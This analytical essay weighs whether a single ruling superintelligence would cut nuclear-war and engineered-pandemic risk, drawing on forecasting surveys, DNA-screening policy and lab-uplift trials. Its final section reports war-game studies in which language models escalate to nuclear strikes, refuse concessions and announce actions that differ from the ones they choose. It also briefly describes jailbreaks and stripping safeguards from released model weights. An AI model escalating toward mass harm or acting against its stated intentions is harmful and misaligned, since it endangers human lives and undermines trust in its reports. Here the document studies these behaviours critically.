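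Inspections need to be more thorough as arsenals shrink. The world has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of them, 120 would still be missing. That would matter little while states still had thousands, but in a disarmed world whoever held the 120 would be the only nuclear power. A superintelligence might find them by tracking materials, factories and people, though nobody has shown that any system could do this well enough.

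The AI would also have to watch for new nuclear weapons indefinitely, because people would still know how to build them. A minimal enforcer could do this without being a sovereign ruler. Forcing unwilling states to disarm could start a nuclear war.

Partial disarmament might be worse than none. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, cautions that analysts often don't know whether a proposed measure, such as cutting arsenals, would raise or lower the overall risk. Smaller arsenals might do less damage but be easier to destroy in a surprise attack. A single AI would avoid this problem only if it needed no nuclear weapons of its own to stop anyone who cheated on disarmament.

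### What forecasters expect

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) give the fullest estimates of nuclear risk under human-led governance in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a joint study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Between March and August 2024, they surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They asked for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert gave 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. A separate sample of 401 members of the American public gave a median of 10 per cent.

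Estimates varied widely within each group. The middle half of the experts gave estimates from 1 to 18.5 per cent, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent. Participants thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. They spread the rest of the risk fairly evenly over the United States and China, India and Pakistan, the Korean peninsula, and Israel and Iran.

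Williams and colleagues also asked participants how likely various events were before 2030, and how they would change their forecast of catastrophe if they knew each would happen. These are the median answers, with experts first and superforecasters second.

| Event before 2030 | Chance of the event | Forecast of catastrophe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States kills 500 people | 5%; 1.8% | 3.1; 2.8 |
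| Fighting between Russia and another NATO member kills 500 people | 10%; 5.5% | 3; 1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25%; 19% | 2.3; 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25%; 30% | 1.5; 1.2 |
| A non-state group acquires nuclear weapons | 1%; 0.3% | 2; 1.8 |
| A state deliberately uses a nuclear weapon | 1%; 0.5% | 4; 6.7 |
| A state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3%; 0.1% | 3; 3 |
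| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident | 1%; 0.05% | 1; 1 |

The multipliers don't measure cause and effect. A participant might raise her forecast after a clash between Russia and NATO partly because the clash would show how bad relations had already become. An accidental explosion would have left the median forecast unchanged, and about 15 per cent of participants would have lowered theirs because the shock might push governments to act. The median participant also saw no change in risk if missile submarines became easier to detect. This is some evidence against the fear that easier detection would provoke a first strike, although participants were not asked about a power able to destroy every submarine at once.

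For policies, by contrast, Williams and colleagues asked participants to count only the direct effect on risk. They also asked how likely governments were to adopt each one. The experts' median again comes first in each pair.

| Policy | Cut in the risk of catastrophe | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications among all nuclear-armed states | 25%; 15% | 15%; 10% |
| Every nuclear-armed state reviews its safeguards against mistaken or accidental use | 20%; 10% | 15%; 7% |
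| The five permanent Security Council members assess AI in nuclear command and suspend high-risk uses | 20%; 7% | 20%; 9% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the ban on nuclear tests | 10%; 5% | 6.5%; 5% |
| The five permanent members, India and Pakistan sign a treaty to stop making fissile material for weapons | 9%; 3% | 5%; 5% |
| The United States ends the president's sole launch authority | 10%; 3% | 10%; 4% |
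| All six together | 50%; 42% | not asked |

The participants were less concerned about sole authority than one might expect, given the dangers of leaving the decision to one person. About 8 per cent of experts and 11 per cent of superforecasters thought ending it would increase the risk, because the United States would respond more slowly and its threats would be less credible. Both groups preferred crisis communications and safety reviews, which give leaders better information or prevent mistakes but leave the arsenals intact.

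These results limit how much a single AI could reduce the risk in this period. The experts' median estimate of the risk by 2045 is 5 per cent. A perfect AI would remove all of it, but the six policies would already remove half. Compared with human governments that adopted all six, the AI would lower the risk by a further 2.5 percentage points, or about 0.6 points on the superforecasters' figures. However, the six policies are unlikely to come into force together, and a successful AI would keep preventing wars after 2045.

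In October 2025 a Harvard seminar discussed an article based on the study. The abstract of the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* reports the same medians of 5 and 1 per cent and also ranks crisis communications first, but it draws on the same survey, so it does not independently confirm the findings.

A newer study, *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025), covers only the United States and China. It uses expert forecasts to put the chance of a nuclear exchange between them by 2030 at 1.3 per cent. The chance is 3.4 per cent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific region and 1.1 per cent if it does not. The paper also estimates an 11 per cent chance of a large Chinese military operation against Taiwan. If China takes control of the island, the chance of an American nuclear deployment rises to 38 per cent and the chance of a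 nuclear exchange to 2 per cent. The model treats each crisis separately, so it leaves out the danger of two crises at once.

In Aylward and colleagues' survey, 22 per cent of respondents expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. This figure is a share of respondents, not the probability of an attack, and it includes attacks far smaller than a catastrophe.

All these numbers are uncertain. Williams and colleagues concede that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months, and that their sample included few people from East Asia or Eastern Europe. Kwong and colleagues describe eight forecasters with excellent records who in March 2022 estimated the risk of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon during the following month. The highest estimate was 4 million times the lowest. Discussion may not narrow such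 gaps. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of debate about threats to humanity barely brought specialists and superforecasters closer to agreement.

### Luck or deterrence

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and in the most dangerous moments people such as Petrov held back. This record supports the view that human-led governance can handle nuclear weapons. Participants in Williams and colleagues' survey who gave low forecasts argued similarly that the threat of mutual destruction restrains leaders even in wartime, that most leaders are rational, and that safeguards have improved.

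Eighty years without nuclear war are strong evidence against a very high annual risk, but not against a moderate one. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 80 years would have been less than 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been 45 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, 92 per cent. The outcome is therefore only about twice as likely at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, despite the tenfold difference in risk.

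Forecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute faced this difficulty. Some counted no relevant events since 1945, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

Near misses don't settle the matter. If there had been ten, each with a 5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would have been 40 per cent, and luck would have played a large part in survival. But it is very unlikely that each had a 50 per cent chance of ending in war, because the chance of surviving ten such incidents is less than one in a thousand. Either some incidents were less dangerous than they sound, or safeguards and cautious officers usually prevented escalation. Some incidents may also still be secret.

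Another reply is that survivors can only look back on a history in which they were lucky. This is a serious problem for judging the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it. It is much less serious for wars that kill 10 million people or a tenth of humanity, which would leave billions of witnesses. The nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median 8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only 0.55 per cent for extinction or near-extinction. If they are right, most nuclear catastrophes would leave survivors, so the absence of such a catastrophe since 1945 is evidence of restraint.

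The stories of refusal are weaker evidence. Petrov is famous because he was right, and we don't know how many other officers would have reported the warning that night. Still, the cases show that a human who hesitates can be a useful safeguard. Handing the decision to an AI no more reliable than those satellites would have removed that safeguard.

### AI as an exit, or slow pacification

Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that even a small nuclear risk is intolerable if it never ends. At a constant risk of 0.25 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war within 1,000 years would be 92 per cent. They think human institutions make too many mistakes to survive that long. They also think a superintelligence could foresee consequences better than any government and would have no nation or class of its own to favour, so countries might follow its guidance willingly.

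The alternative to a single AI is for economic development to make war gradually less likely. As wealth comes to depend more on skills and technology than on land, countries gain less from conquest. Trade and personal ties between the elites of different countries also give governments more to lose from war. Supporters of a single AI accept that these forces are real but argue that the peaceful trend after the Cold War proved fragile, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the concentration of power in Xi Jinping's hands.

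Slow pacification could keep the total risk of nuclear war low even if the annual risk never reached zero. If the annual risk began at 0.25 per cent and halved every 20 years, the chance of a nuclear war over the whole of the future would be about 7 per cent. The disagreement is therefore about the trend in annual risk, and respondents who expect more nuclear states and a war over Taiwan give little reason to think that it is falling now.

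Even a permanent risk of nuclear war would not justify rushing to build a superintelligence. If the experts' 5 per cent is spread evenly over the years to 2045, waiting another decade for a safer AI would mean accepting about 2.5 percentage points of nuclear risk. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI by more than that. The claim that an AI would have no selfish aims depends on alignment having succeeded, and an obedient AI might still serve one nation's aims.

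### What states have promised about AI in nuclear command

No nuclear-armed state is known to have given an AI authority to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) discusses this agreement alongside the September 2026 meeting between Xi and President Trump. In their accounts of that meeting, China stated that AI must stay under human control, while the United States announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure comes with verification or enforcement.

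The two presidents went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not authorise major operations by itself (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance.

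A wider rule has less support. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a weak source, reports that in December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which calls for exclusive human control over nuclear command. It says that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and that some of them objected that its vague language might restrict military development. It also mentions closed talks on AI among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

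Experts have proposed more precise limits. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes ideas from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published before the September meeting. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants a ban on AI that attacks such systems or decides on nuclear use by itself, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without that definition, both governments could promise human control but leave very different decisions to machines.

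A promise about the final decision also doesn't limit AI's influence on the steps before it. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems. Sky News Arabia's report on the American-Chinese understanding warns that if an AI gathers the intelligence, assesses the threat and recommends a response, an officer with no time or independent information may approve the recommendation as a formality. The officer would still have the authority to refuse but little basis for doing so. Neither country could easily tell whether the other had come to rely on AI in this way, because satellites can't inspect software as they can count missile silos.

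## Engineered pandemics: what a single AI would change

An engineered pandemic is caused by a pathogen that people have built or altered and then released, on purpose or by accident. A laboratory able to make a dangerous virus can be harder to find by satellite than a missile silo, because it may look like any other building. A single aligned superintelligence could reduce the risk by stopping anyone from making such a pathogen, or by catching outbreaks early and limiting the deaths. Worldwide authority matters mainly for prevention, since each country can build most of its own defences against an outbreak.

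### How the risk differs from nuclear war

Nuclear weapons require rare material and large plants, but dangerous biological work requires much less, so many more people could attempt it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that unlicensed laboratories have operated in the United States until someone found them by accident. The research is also dual-use, meaning it can serve medicine or an attacker. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from August 2026 in which an AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria and could lead to new treatments, but the study shows that AI can now help design a complete virus.

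Proving who caused an epidemic is difficult. After an anthrax leak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations formed a line downwind of a military plant. A disease that spreads easily from person to person, which anthrax rarely does, would be harder to trace. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory body, thinks investigators are still not fully ready to identify the next attacker, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

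This weakens deterrence, because a government can't credibly threaten an attacker it may never identify, and a small group may have no territory to strike. Attackers do have other reasons to hold back. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that many participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament saw little strategic value in biological weapons, which are hard to develop and impossible to aim. Others thought the weapons might appeal to a state that wanted a deterrent but had no nuclear weapons, or to a group that wanted to kill everyone.

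The tournament's superforecasters gave a median 0.8 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The experts on biological risk gave 3 per cent, while the nuclear experts gave 8 per cent for nuclear weapons. Only seven of the biological experts completed the final survey, which also predates most of the recent progress in AI. For natural pathogens, the superforecasters' median was 1 per cent and the experts' was 0.85 per cent. The superforecasters therefore rated natural disease as at least as great a danger as engineered disease, and policing laboratories would do almost nothing to reduce the natural risk.

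### From intent to outbreak

An attacker has to learn how to make a pathogen, obtain the genetic material, succeed in the laboratory and release something that spreads faster than people can respond. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of getting through each stage is 20 per cent, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all four is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. Halving the chance at every stage cuts the total to 0.01 per cent, a sixteenth of what it was. Modest barriers at several stages can therefore reduce the attacker's chance of success as much as near-perfect control of one. Conversely, an AI model that doubled the attacker's chance at every stage would multiply the total by 16.

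A single AI could weaken some motives for an attack. If it guaranteed every state's security, no state would need a biological deterrent. It could do much less about the few people who would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, unless it watched them. Weakening motives also would not prevent accidents. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that killed more than 1,000 people by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected 0.68.

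Limiting access to knowledge now largely means limiting what AI models will explain. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the refusals. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. A careless release in one country can then help attackers everywhere, so national rules can't fully protect anyone. A single AI could forbid such releases worldwide, but it couldn't withdraw information that has already been published. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can rebuild viruses from synthetic DNA.

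### Screening DNA and inspecting laboratories

Researchers usually buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which gives governments a convenient place to intervene. A supplier that screens its orders compares each one with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening is voluntary in most places. Gammack complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip the checks may take customers from those who don't. His company sells synthetic DNA and screens its orders, so he would benefit commercially if competitors had to screen too, but the problem is real.

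Human institutions have been slow to act on nucleic acid synthesis screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American practice back to 2002, when scientists first synthesised poliovirus, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by FAI, one of the letter's organisers.

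The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software tested by a government institute, check who their customers are and report suspicious orders. Laboratory DNA printers must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, and a later president could revise it.

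Even good screening misses some dangerous orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90 per cent of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those caught a dangerous order, an order sent to a random supplier would be stopped 72 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers were lax would do better, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers unsure which ones are. Screening software also needs constant maintenance. In October 2025 researchers showed that some AI-redesigned proteins could evade it in computer tests, though screening companies released fixes before the study appeared.

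A single AI could require every DNA supplier in the world to screen orders, and could update all their screening software at once. Trade might achieve part of this without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules on market access could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That incentive doesn't apply to a supplier with no American customers, or to a government that makes its own DNA.

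Laboratory oversight has the same weakness at national borders. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports on an American policy that rules out some research as too dangerous and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for the rest, but the policy can't expose another state's secret programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans such programmes but provides no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a very large one after joining. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster predicted that experts would suspect seven countries of having active programmes by 2050, while the median among biological experts was 10.5. An AI with the power to inspect any building could settle such suspicions, and this is the clearest addition it would make to what states can already do.

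### Catching and containing an outbreak

If prevention fails, early detection saves many lives because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner means finding it when a sixteenth as many people have the disease. An AI could look for unusual patterns in hospital records and in samples from sewage or airports. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Radical Numerics claims that the model it developed can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

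Governments sometimes hide outbreaks, as China did in early 2003 when it concealed the extent of the SARS epidemic. The current international rules, adopted later, require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency, but the organisation can't inspect a country without its permission. A ruling AI could collect samples without permission. Where a government is willing to report, however, how quickly it detects an outbreak depends on sensors, laboratories and trained staff, which it can already pay for.

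Designing a vaccine may take only a small part of the time needed to make it available. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. A superintelligence that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved only days, and to save months it would have to shorten trials, find a safe substitute for them or have factories ready in advance. AI can already help with production to some extent. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making one protein from $698 to $422 per gram, according to Hindustan Times, although people still had to keep the laboratory running.

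Masks, protective suits and air filters can be used without knowing what the pathogen is, so they can help before any vaccine exists. Governments can stockpile them without an AI. A worldwide authority could stop countries from hoarding them in an emergency, though countries would have much less reason to hoard if they all had ample stocks.

The table separates what states could do for themselves, with AI tools, from what they could achieve only under a common authority.

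| Stage | What states could do with AI help | What worldwide authority would add |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Require safeguards on AI models that companies build or sell at home | An end to unsafe releases in other countries |
| Genetic material | Make screening compulsory for every supplier in their market | Control of suppliers in states that refuse to screen |
| Laboratory work | License and inspect their own laboratories | Inspection of secret state programmes |
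| Spread | Test for new diseases and share the results | Access to outbreaks that a government wants to hide |
| Treatment and protection | Stockpile equipment, clean indoor air and prepare vaccine factories | Fair distribution during an emergency |

The authority in the right-hand column could be a minimal enforcer, a world government or a treaty body with real powers. A superintelligence might do this authority's work better, but intelligence alone wouldn't give it a right of entry.

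### How much surveillance full prevention would require

Reducing the number of attacks is much easier than ruling them out. To rule them out, an authority would have to know about every machine that can make DNA, every store of dangerous material and every laboratory, including hidden ones. Because a small room may be enough to prepare an attack, the authority would also need some way to see inside private buildings, which leads to surveillance like Bostrom's camera necklaces.

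Even very accurate surveillance would flag many innocent people. Suppose 10 million people have the relevant skills and 100 of them are planning an attack. A system that detects 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would find 99 plotters, miss one and flag about 10,000 innocent people. Roughly one in 100 of the people flagged would be guilty. A superintelligence might make fewer mistakes, but it would need detailed information about people's work and intentions, which rulers could use against their critics.

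Watching equipment and materials is less intrusive than watching people. A DNA printer that checks each job before running it, as the new American policy requires, needs no camera in its owner's home. Such controls could stop most unskilled attackers, but would do less against someone who already had the material and access to a laboratory. A minimal enforcer that aimed at full prevention would therefore need to see almost everything, even though it prohibited very little. An enforcer that policed only nuclear weapons could concentrate on scarce materials and large plants. If the minimal enforcer accepted a small remaining risk of engineered pandemics, it could watch far less, provided good defences kept any outbreak from becoming a catastrophe.

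### What the forecasts say about AI and safeguards

The main estimates come from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Large language models (LLMs) are the type of AI behind chatbots. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how that chance would change under various conditions. The table gives the experts' medians. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the annual risk stays constant.

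| Condition | Annual risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% | 4% |

Experts estimated that safeguards would cut the annual risk in that scenario by about two-thirds, from 1.25 per cent (not 1.5) to 0.4 per cent. A perfect single AI would then have only the remaining 0.4 points a year to remove. But the safeguards they were asked about were demanding. Developers would have to keep the weights of advanced models private and prevent jailbreaks, and major economies would have to make suppliers screen both orders and customers. Companies still publish the weights of capable models, and the new American policy covers only some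 buyers. If the experts are right, human-led governance could achieve most of the reduction, but it hasn't yet.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a simple model based on past cases and expert judgement. If AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and significantly helped with planning attacks, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Reviewers gave similar median estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

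Most participants in the 2025 survey thought no AI would match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts would put the annual risk at 1.5 per cent today. This means assuming that skill on a written test carries over to the laboratory, and an experiment in the summer of 2025 cast doubt on that assumption.

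### What happened in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. The trial randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Five people in the internet group (6.6 per cent) and four in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

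With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A large benefit from those models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

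The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to join the tasks into a complete project. But the models date from mid-2025. Researchers at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation who read the participants' conversations found that the AI often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Newer models might give better advice without improving anyone's hands-on skill, so how far the result still holds depends largely on which obstacle mattered more.

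Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results came out. The median forecasts were that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would succeed. After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters revisited their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said it would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without. The 2025 survey's figure of 1.5 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the present risk, although 0.2 per cent may be too low if the newest models are much more useful.

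Evidence from computer tasks is less reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. It adds that people with some university training may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it on plans for a catastrophic scenario, although assessors judged none of the plans fully viable. No published trial has measured how much AI helps experienced biologists, the people most likely to succeed, at the laboratory bench.

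The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), one of the newest developer assessments, compared how well novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using the developer's own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, whose weights are public. It concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial was small, included one extreme result, covered a single pathogen and involved no laboratory work. Comparing a new model with a public one also mainly measures what the new model adds to the help people can already get. If every developer used this test, overall risk could rise even though each new release looked harmless.

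### AI as both cause and cure

AI itself would create much of the risk that a single AI might remove. In the 2025 survey, AI capabilities account for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points. Critics can fairly object that it makes little sense to build the most powerful AI of all to undo what weaker ones have done, when people could restrict the weaker ones directly.

Supporters reply that a monopoly would remove the danger, which comes from many people having the capability. As long as dozens of developers can build a model that helps attackers, everyone's safety depends on the least careful of them. An AI that no rival could overrule could stop all other developers from building or releasing such models. This is a good argument for worldwide control of dangerous models but a weaker one for superintelligence, because governments could create the same monopoly by licensing a few supervised developers,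 if they could agree on this and enforce it.

A monopoly would also leave some of the risk. People would keep the models they had already downloaded unless the AI found and deleted every copy. The baseline of 0.3 per cent comes from accidents and from skilled people who need no AI, and removing it would also require inspection and surveillance. The monopolist could still make a pathogen, and an obedient AI might do so on command.

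Models that can help an attacker will probably exist for some time before any superintelligence does, so the world needs screening, safeguards and outbreak defences whether or not a superintelligence eventually governs. If these measures held the annual risk of an epidemic killing at least 100,000 people to 0.4 per cent, the risk over ten more years of human-led governance would be about 4 per cent. That is a serious drawback of waiting for a safer AI, but it is a much smaller danger than a 4 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence for good, because most such epidemics would kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

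## How AI systems have acted in simulated crises

Part of the case for a single ruling AI is that it would judge a crisis better than people do. Nobody can test a superintelligence, but since 2024 researchers have put large language models in charge of imaginary states and recorded their decisions. The models often escalate, sometimes to nuclear strikes, when the exercise gives them something to win, but do so much less often otherwise. Few of these studies gave human players the same decisions, so they are stronger evidence of how AI behaves than of whether it behaves better than people.

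### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The most detailed study is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns with no human players.

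Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. To simulate accidents, the program gave any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by one to three steps. Only the side responsible knew when this happened.

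Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear war. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86 per cent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated a less severe choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side took nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

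The 95 per cent figure may be too high because it appears to count every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes. Payne gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for threats in its headline and for actual use in a quotation from Payne. In a press report, *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs wrongly blamed the models for going beyond their own reasoning in 86 per cent of games. The program's random accidents caused those escalations.

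A bigger problem is that the rules rewarded escalation, so a model that played well would look aggressive. A player automatically lost territory if it held back while its opponent escalated, and threats against cities gained little ground until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but victory depended on territory, regardless of how many people would have died.

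### Deadlines and stated reasons

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight games. In one game, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then chose a series of nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into full-scale war.

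Time pressure may not explain all of this change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another, defeat would destroy the regime. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the two effects. He suspects that OpenAI's safety training, in which people rate a model's answers, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a fixed limit, though nobody outside the company can confirm this. Either way, a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought the model much more cautious than it was.

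Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear weapons as a means to their goals. Claude, leading a declining power, wrote that accepting its rival's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally". The scenario it was given included the claim that backing down would set off a cascade of challenges. In another game, Claude cited the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again". Gemini threatened the enemy's cities, writing "we either win together or perish together". GPT-5.2 described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

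These passages suggest that the models took their aims from the prompt and reasoned towards them quite competently. The passages are weaker evidence of why a model acted, since the reason it gave may not be what led to its choice. Payne tried to reduce this doubt by making each model write its assessment before it chose. He thinks the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted by Jacobs, suspects that they may not understand stakes as humans do.

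### Experiments that change the aim

If the prompt supplies an AI system's aim, changing that aim should change its behaviour. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and let them set their own goals. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided both. When League and Dawson instead gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes.

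In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation, arguing that the text models learn from contains a lot about deterrence and coercion and relatively little about de-escalation. League and Dawson concede that a few runs of three cases are not enough to decide between the two explanations. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which may have mattered as much as the missing objective.

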